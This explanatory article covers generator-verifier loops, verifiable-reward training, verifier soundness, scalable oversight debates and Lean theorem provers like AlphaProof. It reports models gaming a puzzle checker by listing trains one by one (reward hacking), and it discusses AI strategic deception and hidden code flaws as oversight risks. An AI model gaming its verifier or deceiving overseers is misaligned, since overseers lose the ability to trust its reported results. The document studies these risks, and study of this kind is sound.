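# Exact verifiers as a basis for overseeing AI, and the tasks that lack one

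## What is a generator-verifier loop?

In a generator-verifier loop, a generator proposes answers to a problem and a verifier accepts, rejects or scores each one. In current AI systems, the generator is usually a large language model, and the verifier can be a computer program, a person or a second model. Developers use these loops to get better answers from a finished model and to train new ones. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, credit training with these loops for most of the recent gains at the frontier of AI, which they find concentrated in mathematics, programming and formal proof. The loop also matters for AI safety because people might be able to rely on the work of a model they cannot trust if they can trust the verifier that checks it.

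Suppose the task is to find two whole numbers, both greater than 1, whose product is 8,051. The generator proposes 71 and 113. The verifier multiplies them, gets 8,023 and rejects the pair. The generator then proposes 83 and 97, whose product is 8,051, so the loop stops. Each check takes one multiplication and uses no information about how the generator found the numbers. The test would be the same for blind guessing, a clever algorithm or a language model that wrote pages of reasoning.

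### Filtering answers and training models

The simpler use of the loop is filtering, in which a program samples candidates from an unchanged model until one passes. Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut (2026), in *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops*, list several systems of this kind: code generators whose output must pass unit tests (short programs that run the code on known inputs and compare the results), theorem provers with a proof checker attached, and mathematical reasoners whose answers a second model scores. In each round, the generator outputs a proposal X, and the verifier returns a score S along with feedback that the generator can use in any way for the next proposal. Each proposal also has a true label Y, 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect, which normally stays hidden during the run because finding it takes a much more demanding check. In their protein-design experiment,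 the structure predictor ESMFold supplied the score, and AlphaFold 3, which is more demanding to run, supplied the label. In the factorisation example, the score and the label always agree, because multiplying the proposed factors shows whether they are correct.

Reddy M and Karmakar calculated how much the gap reduces the benefit of search in an idealised case. Suppose a program samples N candidates and keeps the one with the highest score, where score and true quality both follow a bell curve and have correlation ρ. Quality is then ρ times the score plus noise unrelated to the score. Picking the top score doesn't affect the noise, so the winner's expected quality is ρ times the expected top score, or roughly ρ√(2 ln N). When ρ is 0.5, half the benefit of searching is lost. Making up the loss by sampling more takes about N^(1/ρ²) candidates, which is N to the fourth power when ρ is 0.5.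 That formula holds for very large N but overestimates the number needed when N is small. For ten candidates it gives 10,000, while the exact calculation gives fewer than 600. They also found that ρ predicted the size of the loss poorly outside the bell-curve setting, though better verifiers still led to larger gains from search.

The other use is training, which relies on reinforcement learning. A system tries something and receives a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the system to make high-reward behaviour more probable. The system's way of choosing what to do is called its policy. For a language model, the policy is the model itself, which assigns probabilities to possible responses. In the usual setup, described in *ReSyn* (2026), the model generates a group of answers to one question, the verifier gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0, and the algorithm shifts the model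 towards the answers that got a 1. The cycle then repeats with other questions, and often with the same ones.

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert gives the typical exercise of summing all prime numbers below 20. A few lines of code extract the final number from the model's response and compare it with 77. If they match, the reward is 1, however the model reached the answer. Lambert helped coin the name for this method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The team first planned to call it reinforcement learning with ground truth rewards, but "verifiable" also covers tasks with no single reference answer, such as programming, where unit tests can accept many different correct programs. The idea is older than the name, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points to STaR, a 2022 method that had a model write out its reasoning and then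 trained it on the attempts that succeeded.

Group Relative Policy Optimization, a popular algorithm described in *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), adjusts the model according to how the answers in a group compare. To calculate how strongly each answer pushes the model, and in which direction, it subtracts the group's average reward from the answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If two answers out of eight pass, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the two get a push of about +1.73 each and the other six about −0.58 each. If all eight pass, or all eight fail, every push is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The algorithm gets information about correctness only from the verifier, and Gupta and Joshi note that the algorithm amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including mistakes. A mistake in filtering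 spoils only one answer, but a mistake in training can change the model and so affect its answers to questions the verifier never checked.

### Specifications and errors

A verifier checks candidates against a specification, which states precisely what a candidate must satisfy. In the example above, the specification is that both numbers are whole, that both exceed 1 and that their product is 8,051. If it didn't require both numbers to exceed 1, the generator could answer "1 and 8,051". The verifier would be right to accept that answer, because the fault would be in the specification.

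A verifier is sound if it never accepts a candidate that breaks the specification, and complete if it accepts every candidate that meets it. A verifier that checks only the last digit of the product would accept 3 and 7, whose product is 21, which is a false positive. One that requires the smaller number first would reject 97 and 83, which is a false negative. False negatives of this kind are common in practice. For example, "1/2" and "0.5" are equal, but a program that compares them as text can treat them as different. Gupta and Joshi, who surveyed 58 studies of verifier errors, cite an audit of four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers. The configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers that were mathematically identical to the reference.

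False positives are worse than false negatives for someone who has to rely on the output. If a verifier rejects half of all correct answers but never accepts a wrong one, the search takes about twice as long, but its results are still correct. If instead one candidate in 10,000 is correct and the verifier wrongly accepts one in 100 of the rest, about a hundred wrong answers will pass for every right one. Searching longer doesn't help, because it produces more of both. Verifiers therefore need the lowest false positive rates on hard problems, where correct candidates are rarest.

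An exact checker is a mechanical verifier that follows fixed rules and whose verdict is correct relative to its specification. The multiplication is an example. Human graders and learned judges, which are models that score another model's output, are not exact checkers.

### The problem of scalable oversight

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI on work that people cannot reliably judge without help. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) traces the term to a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues. Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) says these systems may outperform people on most of the skills relevant to a task. The problem affects training as much as use, because the quality of a reward depends on the judgement used to assign it.

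In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) describe a developer who wants to train a model to read hundreds of pages of a company's records and report whether the company has violated each of a set of laws. Someone must decide whether each yes or no is right. A legal expert could read the whole file, but that takes a lot of expert time for a single training label. Guan and colleagues use terms from cryptography to describe this situation, in which a weak verifier faces a powerful prover that it has no reason to trust.

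An exact checker looks like an answer to this, and the most striking example so far comes from mathematics. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with the company's model Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, called it almost unreadable by humans, and Alpöge published no paper explaining it in ordinary mathematical language. The day after the release, the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct.

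Nobody had to follow the argument to trust the result, because several independently written programs checked the steps. One of them checked the entire exported proof in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 processor threads (Sutherland, 2026, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). People did have to read the two-line formal statement of the hypothesis: apart from a list of known exceptions, wherever the Riemann zeta function equals zero, the real part of its input is 1/2. Experts had already vetted that definition. Trust in the result rests on the checkers and the statement, so it doesn't depend on whether Claude is honest or is a better mathematician than everyone who relies on the theorem.

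The legal case has no equivalent of those two lines, because whether a company broke a law depends partly on human judgement. Guan and colleagues have to treat that judgement as a black box that a verifier can consult but not inspect. An exact checker removes the need to trust the generator only when someone can specify what counts as a correct answer.

### Three tests for a verifier

Reddy M and Karmakar judge verifiers by three properties. A good verifier takes far fewer resources to run than it takes to produce a candidate, it is sound, and it is hard to game, meaning that a generator under heavy optimisation pressure cannot learn to get its candidates accepted without doing what the task was meant to require. A verifier can have any two of these properties and lack the third. They hold that verifiers with all three exist today only in formally grounded domains, and name proof kernels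 (the small programs that check each step of a formal proof), program execution and the rules of games.

Some exact checks take too much computation to run repeatedly. Heule (2017), in *Schur Number Five*, settled a century-old question by proving that 160 is the furthest one can colour the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on with five colours before some sum a + b = c has all its numbers in one colour. Inspecting a single colouring is enough to confirm that 160 is reachable. To show that 161 is not, Heule's computers had to rule out every colouring, which took over 14 years of processor time and produced a two-petabyte proof. Checking that proof with a formally verified checker took a little more than 36 years of processor time. The check was sound and could not be gamed, but it was far too slow to use as a reward millions of times. On a closely related problem, in which a and b must differ, *FunSearch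 and Structured SAT Search for Weak Schur Partitions* (2026) reports five lists that divide up the numbers from 1 to 207. A computer can quickly confirm that no number is missing or repeated and go through the 10,609 sums. This check is quick because the result shows only that 207 is reachable, which does not require ruling out every alternative.

A verifier can also take little compute and be hard to game without being sound, if its mistakes are random. Gupta and Joshi count an error as random when its probability depends only on whether the response is correct. A model cannot learn to trigger such errors, because no habit of writing makes them more likely. In one experiment from their survey, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the training questions, and the model Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on a standard set of mathematics problems, compared with 75.85% with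 clean rewards. However, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the researchers reversed 30%. The same verifier would be nearly useless as a filter on hard problems because, as explained earlier, correct answers to them are rare.

The last combination, a verifier that takes little compute and is sound but easy to game, is possible because soundness is relative to a specification. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models puzzles that asked for a general rule separating eastbound from westbound trains. The checker tested only whether each train got the right label, and some models passed by listing the trains one by one. The checker applied its specification correctly, but the specification did not require a general rule. Earning the reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure is called reward hacking.

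### Verifier's law

The best-known statement of why verifiers matter comes from the AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*. It holds that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will eventually solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. Wei breaks verifiability down into five conditions:

1. Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
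2. Fast to verify: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. Scalable to verify: many solutions can go through the check at the same time.
4. Low noise: the verdict tracks the quality of the solution as closely as possible.
5. Continuous reward: it is easy to rank many solutions to one problem, beyond sorting them into right and wrong.

Finding the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven unit hexagons meets all five conditions. Wei's counterexample is a diet of only bison and broccoli, which is quick to propose but takes years to test on a population. The fifth condition is the most flexible, since averaging right-or-wrong verdicts over many problems gives a graded score.

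As evidence, Wei points to the benchmarks of the past decade, most of which were easy to verify and have been solved by AI. But this record includes few hard-to-verify tasks for comparison because, as Wei also observes, a benchmark that fails the first four conditions would struggle to become popular. "Proportional" is also imprecise, because Wei proposes no way to measure how verifiable a task is. Whether checking is easier than solving also varies a good deal from task to task.

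The law is a claim about what developers can train AI to do, not about safety. The second and third conditions together require that checking take little time and compute. The fourth is weaker than soundness, and none of the five rules out a check that a model could game. The conditions also don't distinguish beneficial tasks from harmful ones. For example, a program can objectively check whether a piece of code breaks into a test server, in seconds and thousands of times in parallel, so the law predicts that AI will become good at breaking into servers.

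## Is checking an answer easier than producing one?

Generator-verifier loops are most useful when checking an answer takes much less work than finding one. The P ≠ NP conjecture in theoretical computer science concerns this gap, but it covers far fewer tasks than the slogan "verification is easier than generation" suggests. People who expect checking to normally be easier often cite the conjecture as support.

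### P versus NP

A problem belongs to the class P if some program solves it in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length, such as its square or cube. A yes-or-no problem belongs to the class NP if every "yes" has a certificate, a short piece of evidence that a program can check in polynomial time, and nothing passes that check when the answer is "no".

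The number 83 is a certificate that 8,051 has a factor between 2 and 90, and a single division confirms it. Someone without the certificate could try 2, 3, 4 and so on, and would reach 83 on the 82nd division. For a 200-digit number, the same search could take about 10¹⁰⁰ divisions, while checking a proposed factor would still take one.

Every problem in P is also in NP, because a checker that can solve the problem itself can ignore the certificate. The P versus NP question, which *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) states in a footnote, is whether every problem whose answers can be checked in polynomial time can also be solved in polynomial time. Most computer scientists believe the answer is no. If they are right, some problems have answers that are easy to check but, at least in the worst case, very hard to find.

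That still leaves many problems in NP with no such gap. One of Wei's examples is adding two 900-digit numbers, where checking a proposed sum takes about as much work as doing the addition. A sound check has to read every digit, any of which could be wrong, and adding the numbers takes little more work than that. Membership in NP also guarantees short certificates only for "yes" answers, and Heule's two-petabyte Schur proof, described earlier, was for a "no". The conjecture doesn't apply to tasks that nobody has stated as a formal problem.

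### The halting problem

*Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, by the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth, gives a case where checking an answer is harder than producing one. It is easy to write a program that halts, meaning that it eventually finishes instead of running forever. A program that prints one word and stops will do. But no program can correctly decide, for every program someone might submit, whether it halts.

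The standard argument, which goes back to Alan Turing in 1936, assumes that there is a program, H, that correctly reports whether any given program would halt on any given input, and derives a contradiction. A programmer could use H to write a second program, D, that reads the text of a program and checks whether that program would halt when run on its own text. D then loops forever if H reports that the program would halt, and halts if H reports that it would run forever. When D runs on its own text, it halts exactly when H reports that it won't, which contradicts the assumption that H is always correct.

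Wentworth concludes that checking is easier than producing "among problems for which verification is easy", which is a much weaker claim than saying it is easier in general. He adds in the comments that everyday experience misleads people for a similar reason. People mostly outsource tasks whose results they can judge, so the delegated work they see is unusually easy to check.

Several commenters objected that the example compares two different tasks, because the generator can choose any program while the verifier must handle every program. One showed that checking can't be harder than generating when both sides face the same question. If some procedure finds a proof whenever one exists, the verifier can ignore the generator's output and run that procedure itself. This is correct, but an overseer doesn't choose what work an AI submits, and in that respect is closer to Wentworth's verifier.

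However, an overseer can refuse work that is hard to judge. Another commenter compared the halting task to building a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Anyone can build a twelve-inch pile, but judging a pile of 6.0000001 inches would take very precise instruments and a decision about what "tall" means. The person who asked for the pile can avoid this problem by asking for a taller one. Similarly, someone who asked for a program that halts can reject any program whose behaviour is unclear. Wentworth replied that a hostile generator would look for submissions that seem clear but aren't.

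### Asking for a certificate

A different reply also covers hostile generators. Another commenter pointed out that the generator in the halting example never backs up its claim that the program halts. An overseer could require every program to come with a proof that it halts, and reject any pair whose proof is too hard to check. The verifier would then only have to check that each step of the proof follows the rules, rather than work out for itself whether the program halts.

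Euclid's algorithm, which finds the largest number that divides two positive whole numbers a and b, shows how this works. While b is not zero, the program replaces a with b, and b with the remainder from dividing the old a by the old b. To prove that the loop ends, the author names a quantity that falls on every pass, in this case b. The checker then confirms that a remainder is always smaller than the divisor and never negative. A whole number cannot keep falling without going below zero, so the loop ends after at most as many passes as the starting value of b. The checker proves this for every possible input without running the program.

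The drawback is that the checker rejects some good programs. Consider a loop that halves n when n is even, replaces it with 3n + 1 when n is odd, and stops when n reaches 1. Starting from 27, n climbs as high as 9,232 before the loop stops after 111 steps. Because n often rises, it can't serve as the quantity that proves the loop stops by falling at every step. Seeing the loop stop for a billion starting values doesn't prove that it stops for all of them. Without a proof, the checker has to reject the program, even if it does always stop.

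Better proof rules would let a checker accept more programs, but no sound mechanical checker can have rules that cover every program that halts on all inputs. If a program halts on one fixed input, a complete log of the run proves it. For the Collatz program started at 27, that log has only 111 steps. But logs can be arbitrarily long, and no general method can compute a limit on their length in advance. If one could, we could decide whether any program halts by running it up to the limit, and that is known to be impossible.

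So the verifier is sound but incomplete. This is usually a good tradeoff, because the generator can often write another program that does the same job and is easier to prove things about. It is a bad one if nobody can prove anything about any of the useful programs. Rice's theorem extends the impossibility result from halting to almost every question about what a program does, but a generator can supply proofs for those questions too.

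In software, the idea goes back to George Necula's 1997 paper *Proof-Carrying Code*. The owner of a computer sets a safety policy, such as which parts of memory an outside program may read and write. The supplier of a program must attach a formal proof that it obeys the policy, and finding that proof can be hard. The receiving computer works out from the code what the proof must establish, then checks the proof. It doesn't matter who wrote the program or whether they are honest. If someone alters the code on the way, either the proof no longer fits and the computer refuses to run the program, or the altered version still obeys the policy.

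### Finding flaws and ruling them out

Security is a harder case, because the buyer of a program wants to know that an attacker has no way in. Wentworth argues that writing secure software is easier than verifying that software is secure. The commenter with the sand pile agreed, explaining that a defender has to search everywhere for a flaw that an attacker could have hidden anywhere. But a claimed flaw is usually easy to check, since whoever found it can demonstrate the attack. On this view, overseers could have AI systems look for flaws in the work of other AI systems, and people would only have to confirm what they found.

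Another commenter asked how that process could ever end. Fixing reported flaws one by one gives no reason to believe that none remain. The same asymmetry appears in NP. An input that triggers a flaw is a short certificate that the program has one, but there may be no short certificate that a program has no flaws. A proof of security would supply one, if someone can state what security means for that program.

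The two sides also disagreed about how often people would fail to recognise a flaw after someone had pointed it out. Wentworth argued that such cases would mostly go unnoticed, so the lack of known examples proves little, and suggested that the unreliability of juries is a sign that such cases exist. The commenter replied that one can look for flaws that take an hour, ten hours or a hundred hours to confirm. The commenter had looked at results from the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and thought laypeople could quickly recognise the tricks once someone explained them. That is some evidence against Wentworth, but people wrote those tricks, and an AI that is better at programming than its overseers might hide flaws that are harder to explain.

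### Delegating work that nobody has specified

Wentworth thinks this question explains most of his disagreement with Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher. In the 2024 post *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, he says Christiano believes that checking solutions is generally easy. If so, it would make sense to have AI systems do alignment research, the work of making AI systems do what people want, and to check the results. Wentworth disagrees, and expects that if he thoroughly researched a random object in his house, such as his chair or keyboard, he would usually find that it made his life worse in ways he had missed and would have paid to fix. For instance, his neck has often become sore at a desk, and he had to investigate before he realized that the screen was at the wrong angle. Manufacturers have little reason to fix faults that buyers don't notice.

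Some commenters thought that the post misdescribed Christiano. One of them noted that it conflates the claim that checking is easy with the claim that checking is easier than producing. A buyer may well miss the faults in a refrigerator, but would find it far harder to build a better one. Wentworth's examples of household goods are therefore evidence against the first claim but not the second.

People have reason to delegate if checking an answer is easier than producing one, but a safe result may require that every essential property be easy to check. Wentworth responded that the plan is blocked if people's survival depends on an AI system having even one property that nobody can easily check. One of his candidates is the absence of strategic deception. Christiano's defenders could reply that overseers will catch many forms of deception, and the disagreement would then be about how much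 harm a single missed case would do.

Wentworth also argues that most real-world problems are outside NP. He can't write a program that tests whether a refrigerator is the best one for him by his own long-term values. A formal proof wouldn't help either, because he couldn't tell whether its assumptions about his values were right. A commenter replied that NP is the wrong concept here. Some formal problems are probably outside NP, such as counting all the ways to make a logical formula true, but anyone can describe a slow program that solves them, whereas nobody can do that for choosing the refrigerator. The commenter is right that the obstacle isn't a lack of computing power. The same point limits the certificate reply, since a proof needs a precise statement to prove.

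Jan Leike is more optimistic in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024). He thinks evaluation is easier than generation, "in particular for alignment research", and wants people to evaluate alignment research done by AI systems instead of doing all of it themselves. His example in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* is a large codebase written by a model. People would struggle to find all the bugs, but if a second model pointed to a possible bug, they could tell much more easily whether it was real.

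At OpenAI, Leike and colleagues tested this idea by training a critic model on code into which people had deliberately inserted bugs. The critic missed fewer bugs than ChatGPT did, although the test bugs were the same kind it was trained on. The team then asked people to tell working solutions from failing ones without running the code. People with the critic's help did better on average, but the difference was not statistically significant, and Leike called the verdict "a resounding 'maybe'". A stronger critic might do better. Even a clear success would have shown only that AI helps people check code, where tests could reveal the right answer afterwards. Leike acknowledges that alignment research often has no such answer to check against.

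### Preparing the check in advance

Some work is harder to check than to produce, even when the problem is formally decidable and the generator isn't hostile. Wei's examples include essays, which can take longer to fact-check than to write, and the bison-and-broccoli diet. He also argues that people can make checking easier by doing part of the work before any answer arrives. With an answer key, marking a competition mathematics problem takes a moment. With good test cases, a computer can check a program that would be tedious to read. Preparation helps less with a request such as "Name a Dutch soccer player". A list of famous players would settle many answers immediately, but an obscure name would still need research.

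Preparing a check in advance saves time if it is used often enough. Suppose reading one solution takes half an hour, while writing a good set of tests takes ten hours but makes each later check almost instant. After 20 solutions, testing takes less total time than reading, and a training run may need to check many thousands.

An answer key only works if someone already knows the answer, so developers can use it to train a model on solved problems but not to confirm a solution to an open one. A certificate can confirm a solution to an open problem because the generator supplies it along with the answer. Tests don't require a known solution either, but they cover only the cases someone thought to include. *LLM verification* (2025) lists whether code passes a specific test as easy to verify, and whether it fulfils a specification as laborious to verify. A developer who runs the test instead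 of checking the specification saves work partly by checking less.

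## How does a proof checker train a model?

A proof checker works without an answer key or test cases, so it can reward a model for solving problems that nobody has solved. Most recent work uses Lean, the language used for the Riemann hypothesis proof described earlier.

### What a Lean proof looks like

A proof assistant such as Lean takes both the statement of a theorem and its proof as code. Here is a complete Lean proof that if P and Q are both true, then Q and P are both true:

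```
theorem swap (P Q : Prop) (h : P ∧ Q) : Q ∧ P := by
  constructor
  · exact h.right
  · exact h.left
```

The first line is the statement. It introduces two propositions, P and Q, and an assumption, h, that both hold (∧ means "and"). The goal, Q ∧ P, comes after the last single colon. The other three lines are tactics, small programs that change the list of goals still to prove. The first tactic splits the goal into two, Q and P. The second proves Q with the right half of h, and the third proves P with the left half. The proof is complete when no goals remain.

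Running the tactics produces a proof term, a data structure that contains the whole argument. Here the term is the pair ⟨h.right, h.left⟩. Lean treats a proposition as a type, in the programmer's sense of a kind of data, and a proof as a value of that type. A value of type Q ∧ P is a pair containing a proof of Q and then a proof of P. Lean's kernel checks that each part of the term has the type its position requires. If the last two lines of the proof were swapped, the pair would have a proof of P where a proof of Q belongs, and Lean would reject it.

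Longer proofs work the same way but rely on Mathlib, a community library. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (Ju, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the library had over 267,000 theorems and 127,000 definitions. The kernel checks only the term, regardless of who or what chose the tactics. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a language model repeatedly reads the current assumptions and goals, writes a tactic or a term, and uses the checker to find out whether the proof has progressed.

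### AlphaProof

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof learned to prove theorems this way. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes its training. A network with 3 billion parameters first learned to predict text by training on about 300 billion tokens (word fragments) of code and mathematics. It then learned to imitate about 300,000 steps from human-written proofs in Mathlib.

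After that, the system needed problems to practise on. AlphaZero, DeepMind's earlier system for Go and chess, could start every game from the same position, but a theorem prover needs a new statement for each proof, and people had written relatively few in Lean. The team therefore fine-tuned a Gemini language model to translate about 1 million problems from ordinary language into Lean. The model produced many different translations of each problem, for a total of about 80 million formal statements.

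Training then repeated four steps:

1. A scheduling program picks a statement and decides at random whether AlphaProof should try to prove it or disprove it.
2. The network reads the assumptions and open goals, suggests tactics, and estimates how many steps remain.
3. A search program tries the tactics in Lean, discards any that fail, and explores the most promising branches further. If a tactic splits a goal into parts, every part needs a proof, so the search gives priority to the part that looks hardest.
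4. If the search finds a complete proof or disproof, the network trains on its steps. It learns to suggest the tactics that worked and to predict how far each goal was from completion.

Each tactic subtracts one point from a proof's score, and when a proof branches, only the longest branch counts. This favours short proofs that divide the work evenly between branches. Failed attempts do not change the network. A better network finds proofs that the previous version missed, and those proofs become new training data. By the end of training, only a fraction of the 80 million statements remained undecided. With 300 search steps per problem, the final network solved about 30% of past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Early versions solved a smaller share even with far more steps.

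This main phase took about 80,000 TPU-days, equivalent to running 4,000 of Google's AI chips for 20 days. Translating the problems took about 100,000 TPU-days.

### Why mistranslated problems still help

The translations were often wrong. Shortly before the 2024 olympiad, the translation system correctly translated 60% of a sample of 50 olympiad problems when given one attempt at each, and only 33% of the combinatorics problems. These errors did little harm in training, because Lean checks a proof against the formal statement, not the original problem.

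Mistranslating a problem into Lean only changes the question. Suppose a problem asks for a proof that n − m + m = n for whole numbers where m is no larger than n, and the translation leaves out the condition on m. Subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 2 − 3 + 3 equals 3 rather than 2, and the translated statement is false. AlphaProof can still prove that it is false, and the disproof is correct reasoning about subtraction. An error in an answer key is much worse, because it rewards wrong answers and penalises right ones.

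Some of the mistranslated questions are too easy to teach much. Leaving out a condition can make a statement obviously false, and adding contradictory assumptions makes anything provable. Hubert and colleagues found that AlphaProof often settled the incorrect translations quickly. The scheduler never returned to a statement that AlphaProof had disproved, and it gave low priority to statements that AlphaProof had proved several times in a row. Other mistranslations were interesting problems in their own right.

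None of this helps someone who wants the original problem solved, since a proof of a different statement doesn't solve it. For its evaluations, DeepMind used statements that people had written in Lean by hand.

### Training on one hard problem

AlphaProof can also train while working on a single problem. When ordinary search fails, a Gemini model writes hundreds of thousands of variants of the problem, including special cases, generalisations and lemmas that might help. The variants don't have to be true, because AlphaProof can learn from disproving them. A copy of the trained network then runs the same learning loop on the variants and the original problem together.

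Hubert and colleagues tested this on 189 problems they had kept out of training, all from the Putnam, an American undergraduate competition. With 12 TPU-hours of search per problem, AlphaProof solved 39.4% of them. Training on variants of each problem raised the share to 56.1% but used 500 TPU-days per problem, a thousand times as much computation.

The method's best-known result came at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Experts translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand. Several required an answer as well as a proof, so a Gemini model proposed 500 candidate answers, and AlphaProof eliminated many by disproving them. In searches of up to ten minutes each, it ruled out 99% of the wrong candidates for one problem and 98% for another, but only 7% for a third. It then proved both algebra problems and the number theory problem, which took two to three days of variant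 training each. One of the three was solved by only five human contestants. AlphaProof did not solve either combinatorics problem. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, which was one point short of gold and made them the first AI system to reach medal level, with a silver-medal score.

### Provers since AlphaProof

That result is now well behind the state of the art. Among the later systems that Ju and colleagues list, Harmonic's Aristotle performed at gold-medal level on the 2025 olympiad, and AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent each solved all 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam. According to *Numina Fuse* (Asher, Cao and colleagues, 2026), by September 2026 several systems had reportedly solved all 672 problems in PutnamBench, the collection from which DeepMind took its 189.

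Special training also matters less than it did. *Eureka* (2026) presents a public proof service that runs on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, an open-weight model with no additional training for the task. The service proved 670 of the 672 PutnamBench problems and completed 850 of 866 program-verification tasks. Asher and colleagues gave seven models one attempt each at 52 lemmas from finished Lean projects. Each model solved at least 45, at 4 to 53 cents per solved lemma. These systems use Lean as a filter and a source of feedback, without training the model further.

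Provers are now also used on research problems. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas et al., 2026) reports that an agent resolved 9 of 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, for a few hundred dollars per problem. It also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of integer sequences. A basic loop that alternated between a language model and Lean solved the same nine Erdős problems but cost more on the hardest ones. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a broad range of new results from an internal model, with Lean versions of proofs.

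### The learning signal in numbers

AlphaProof learns by imitating its successes. Developers who train language models with Lean often use the group-relative method described earlier, which also learns from failures. If a model makes eight attempts at a theorem and one passes, the average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. The method then weights the successful attempt by (1 − 0.125) / 0.33, or about +2.65, and each failure by about −0.38.

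If a share p of the attempts pass, each success gets a push of √((1 − p)/p) and each failure gets −√(p/(1 − p)). An attempt with the rarer outcome therefore has a larger effect on the model. If seven of eight attempts pass, each success gets about +0.38 and the single failure gets about −2.65.

A group in which every attempt fails provides no training signal, which is a serious problem for hard theorems. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts will fail all eight attempts in a group about 99.2% of the time, so almost all the computation is wasted. If it succeeds one time in ten, about 57% of groups contain both a success and a failure, and if it succeeds half the time, over 99% do. Training is therefore most efficient on problems that the model solves some of the time, and developers need a way to find them.

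AlphaProof's scheduler also prioritizes statements that are new or have a mixed record, although the system doesn't compare attempts within a group. When attempts fail, the scheduler first allows more search, then lowers the priority of statements that AlphaProof never settles. Variants help for the same reason, since a model can learn from an easier version of a theorem it can't yet prove.

Kripner and Straka (2026), in *NanoProof*, built a similar open system. Its one addition is that the scheduler also gives low priority to any theorem the system has proved in a single step, because no shorter proof is possible. They trained it from scratch with less than a ten-thousandth of AlphaProof's computation. It solved 50.8% of a standard set of competition problems, compared with AlphaProof's 99.6%, so choosing problems well did not make up for the difference in computation.

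### Rewarding single steps

When a proof fails, Lean also reports where it failed. Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, turned these reports into rewards for individual tactics. If the whole proof passes, every tactic scores 1. If it fails, tactics before the first error score −0.05, and the tactic with the error and every later tactic score −0.1. The later tactics count as errors because the model wrote them as a continuation of a broken proof.

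The algorithm subtracts the share of attempts that passed from each score. It adds the result to the usual group-relative push, but only at the tactic's first token, which is normally its name. When one attempt in eight passes, the extra push is +0.875 for tactics in the successful proof, −0.175 for tactics before an error and −0.225 from the error onwards. When all eight fail, the extra push is −0.05 before the error and −0.1 from the error onwards. The model therefore still learns to avoid errors more strongly than valid steps, whereas it would learn nothing from these attempts under the ordinary method.

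The gains were small. With 64 attempts per problem, one model's score on a set of competition problems rose from 56.7% to 59.2%, while rewarding whole proofs alone raised it by about 1.2 points. With the same number of attempts, the model's score on a set of undergraduate textbook problems did not improve. Training on the step scores alone also levelled off early, probably because a tactic can be valid without bringing the proof closer to completion.

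*RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) rewarded partial progress as well as finished proofs. The model earned a bonus each time the number of open goals fell, with the kernel checking every step. In the paper's example, which starts with three open goals, an attempt that gets down to one scores higher than an attempt that gets stuck at three, even though both fail. On algebra problems, a 4-billion-parameter model reached a 90% success rate after an average of 4.4 rounds of training with the bonus and 7.0 without it. A 30-billion-parameter model showed a similar gain in speed, and its training was more stable with the bonus. Without it, three of five runs broke down under the same settings.

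The number of open goals is still an imperfect measure of progress. In the proof at the start of this section, the first tactic is essential, but it raises that number from one to two. The bonus also works only if some attempts get further than others. When Li and Shi tried the same idea on software repair, measuring progress by the share of tests passed, no attempt passed any tests, so the bonus had no effect. Even for theorem proving, they call the gains modest and report that much larger speed-ups in their first trials disappeared when they repeated the runs.

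### Waiting for the checker

Training on Lean's verdicts also requires a lot of checking. In Li and Shi's theorem-proving experiments, the accelerator (the chip that runs the model) generated each step in milliseconds, then waited seconds for the proof checker, which ran on ordinary processors. The accelerator was busy less than 10% of the time, even though its memory was full. Buying more accelerators doesn't help when checking is the bottleneck. Li and Shi recommend running many checkers in parallel for each accelerator.

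The share of running time spent on checking depends on the system. In *Eureka*, which searches for proofs but doesn't train the model, generation takes 86% of the running time and Lean takes 9%. Developers can also make the checks faster. DeepMind compiled some of the most common Lean tactics to C, which made some of them run six times as fast. It also capped the size of the numbers that Lean would handle so that runaway calculations couldn't hold up the search.

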